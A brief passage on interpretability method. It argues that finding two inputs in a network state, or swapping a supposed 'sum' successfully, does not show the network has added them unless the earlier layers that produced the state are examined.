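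Finding x and y in the same state wouldn't show whether the network has computed their sum, since it may keep the original numbers after adding them. One would have to examine how the earlier layers produced the state. If they only copied x and y into it, the network hasn't added them yet, even though swapping the "sum" works perfectly.
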